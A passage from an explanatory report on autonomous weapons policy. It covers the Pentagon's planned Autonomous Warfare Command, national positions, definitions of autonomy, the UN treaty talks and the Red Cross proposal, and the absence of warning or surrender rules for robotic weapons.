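On 30 September, Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had approved the command's mission and wanted to name a commander by 7 January and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

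The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Support in Congress looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command would probably give reviewers more autonomous weapons to assess and more pressure to assess them quickly, but it would not change what a weapon may lawfully do.

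### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

In 2023, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic listed all four countries among those that were investing heavily in such technology and had consistently resisted a new binding treaty, though their official positions differ.

In a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". As with the American wording, how much human involvement this requires depends largely on an undefined adjective, in this case "context-appropriate".

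China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in a 2018 paper for the treaty talks it defined them very narrowly. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, act without human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. This definition would exclude a sentry gun with an off switch and almost any other weapon an army might want to buy.

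Russia has argued in the same talks that existing law is sufficient and that each country should choose its own methods of control. Israel has also opposed new binding rules and considers the existing law of armed conflict adequate.

The US position on the need for new law is close to Russia's in the talks. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the US position as a preference for human responsibility and flexible levels of judgement over rigid new standards. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that Russia, India and Turkey supported this position in September 2026, and that Washington made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win backing for it.

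### What counts as autonomous?

China's definition shows how a government can support a ban without giving up any weapons. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons took nearly the opposite approach. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), characterised an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

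According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chairman said on its last day that the test in the final wording is what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or main function. The chairman also said that a particular formation chosen by the people who plan an attack counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of targets from which the machine picks does not.

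The UN group's wording closely matches Directive 3000.09 on the choice of targets. But the Pentagon's exemptions depend partly on how people intend to use a weapon, while the UN group looks at what it can do. If a gun can detect, aim and fire alone, but its makers have always sold it as a remote-controlled weapon, the Pentagon might call it semi-autonomous, while the UN group's wording would probably cover it.

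American analysts disagree about whether the Pentagon's definition needs changing. CSIS wants it to cover targeting software explicitly. It argues that the decision to kill will increasingly happen in programs that coordinate hundreds of drones. The current wording may already cover much of this software, because a drone is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected its target, and software isn't an operator. But explicit wording would prevent a department from reviewing the drones without reviewing the program that commands them. Tan, writing in Just Security, would rather update the existing definitions than overhaul them.

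### The treaty talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The Red Cross has made one of the clearest proposals. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or "designed or used to target humans directly" (ICRC, August 2026). It would restrict other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", which broadly means objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks and air-defence radars. These weapons would not be allowed to attack a house that has become a target because fighters are using it, since a person has to judge how the house is being used.

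This proposal would still allow missile defences and many of the anti-tank weapons that armies want. It would prohibit a machine from deciding to shoot a soldier in the open, even one in a clearly recognisable enemy uniform.

The expert group did not go that far, but after three years of work it adopted a set of "elements" by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the elements' characterisation of the weapons, their statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and their restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

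It also listed what countries including Russia and the United States had weakened at the end. The final text does not refer to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or design and development. Its scope narrowed from all international law to the law of armed conflict. According to the Washington Post's sources, as summarised in Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, American and Russian diplomats also deleted a provision requiring a person to check certain AI-selected targets before a strike.

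Several of the deleted requirements closely resemble the Pentagon's own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and the department's ethical principles call for AI to be "traceable" and "reliable". The United States apparently objects less to the content of these rules than to being obliged to other countries to follow them. It can rewrite its own directive, as it is now doing, but would have to break or leave a treaty to escape the same rules.

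Governments interpret even the agreed words differently. Before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that references to human control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. It also maintained that a weapon could act by itself within limits a person had authorised beforehand. A country that reads the text this way could accept all of it without changing anything it does.

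Support for a treaty has grown nonetheless. By September, 76 states wanted negotiations on binding rules, including 70 members of the Convention, a majority of its membership. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee's votes are not binding, but they do not require consensus.

The Convention's review conference in November needed consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations but did not get agreement. The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weak outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The experts may recommend whether the instrument should be binding, but no country has promised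 that it will be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity, as Anews reported.

### Do any of these texts require a warning?

Directive 3000.09 contains nothing like the Marine Corps chart. The Pentagon does not require an autonomous weapon to warn anyone, to try a milder measure first, or to offer a chance to surrender. The nearest rule requires a weapon to break off an attack or ask an operator when it cannot keep within the intended time, area or other limits. If the man with the knife drops it and raises his hands, attacking him would still fall within the intended time and area, so the rule helps him only if somebody has made surrender one of the other limits.

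The directive covers surrender only indirectly. People who use the weapon must obey the law of war, which forbids attacking anyone who has surrendered. The department also defines an unintended engagement to include force against people whom commanders did not intend to target. That group should normally include a soldier with raised hands, so testers have good reason to measure how often the weapon fires on people who surrender, though the directive does not require them to.

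The law of war generally doesn't require warnings or graded force before an attack on an enemy fighter, so those requirements would have to come from ROE or the law of policing. The directive tells users to follow the applicable ROE but never mentions rules for the use of force (RUF), which a robot guarding the gate of an American base would need. This is a gap, because the directive covers non-lethal weapons and has no exception for guard duty.

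Other safeguards partly fill that gap. Lawyers must check the weapon against all applicable domestic law, including the Fourth Amendment. The standing RUF also require the defense secretary's permission for any weapon not already approved under them. A good reviewer would probably insist on a warning, a milder option and a way to stop. But the reviewer would be adapting rules written for human guards, because no rule covers what a robot must do before it fires.

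The published accounts of the Senate committee's provisions and of the UN elements mention no duty to warn or to use graduated force either. The committee's rule on intervention would let an operator stop an attack on someone who surrendered, if the operator noticed the surrender in time. The UN elements cover only the law of armed conflict, so even a binding version might not apply to a robot guarding a gate in peacetime. The Red Cross proposal would largely remove the question of warnings in war, because it would ban autonomous weapons from targeting people.
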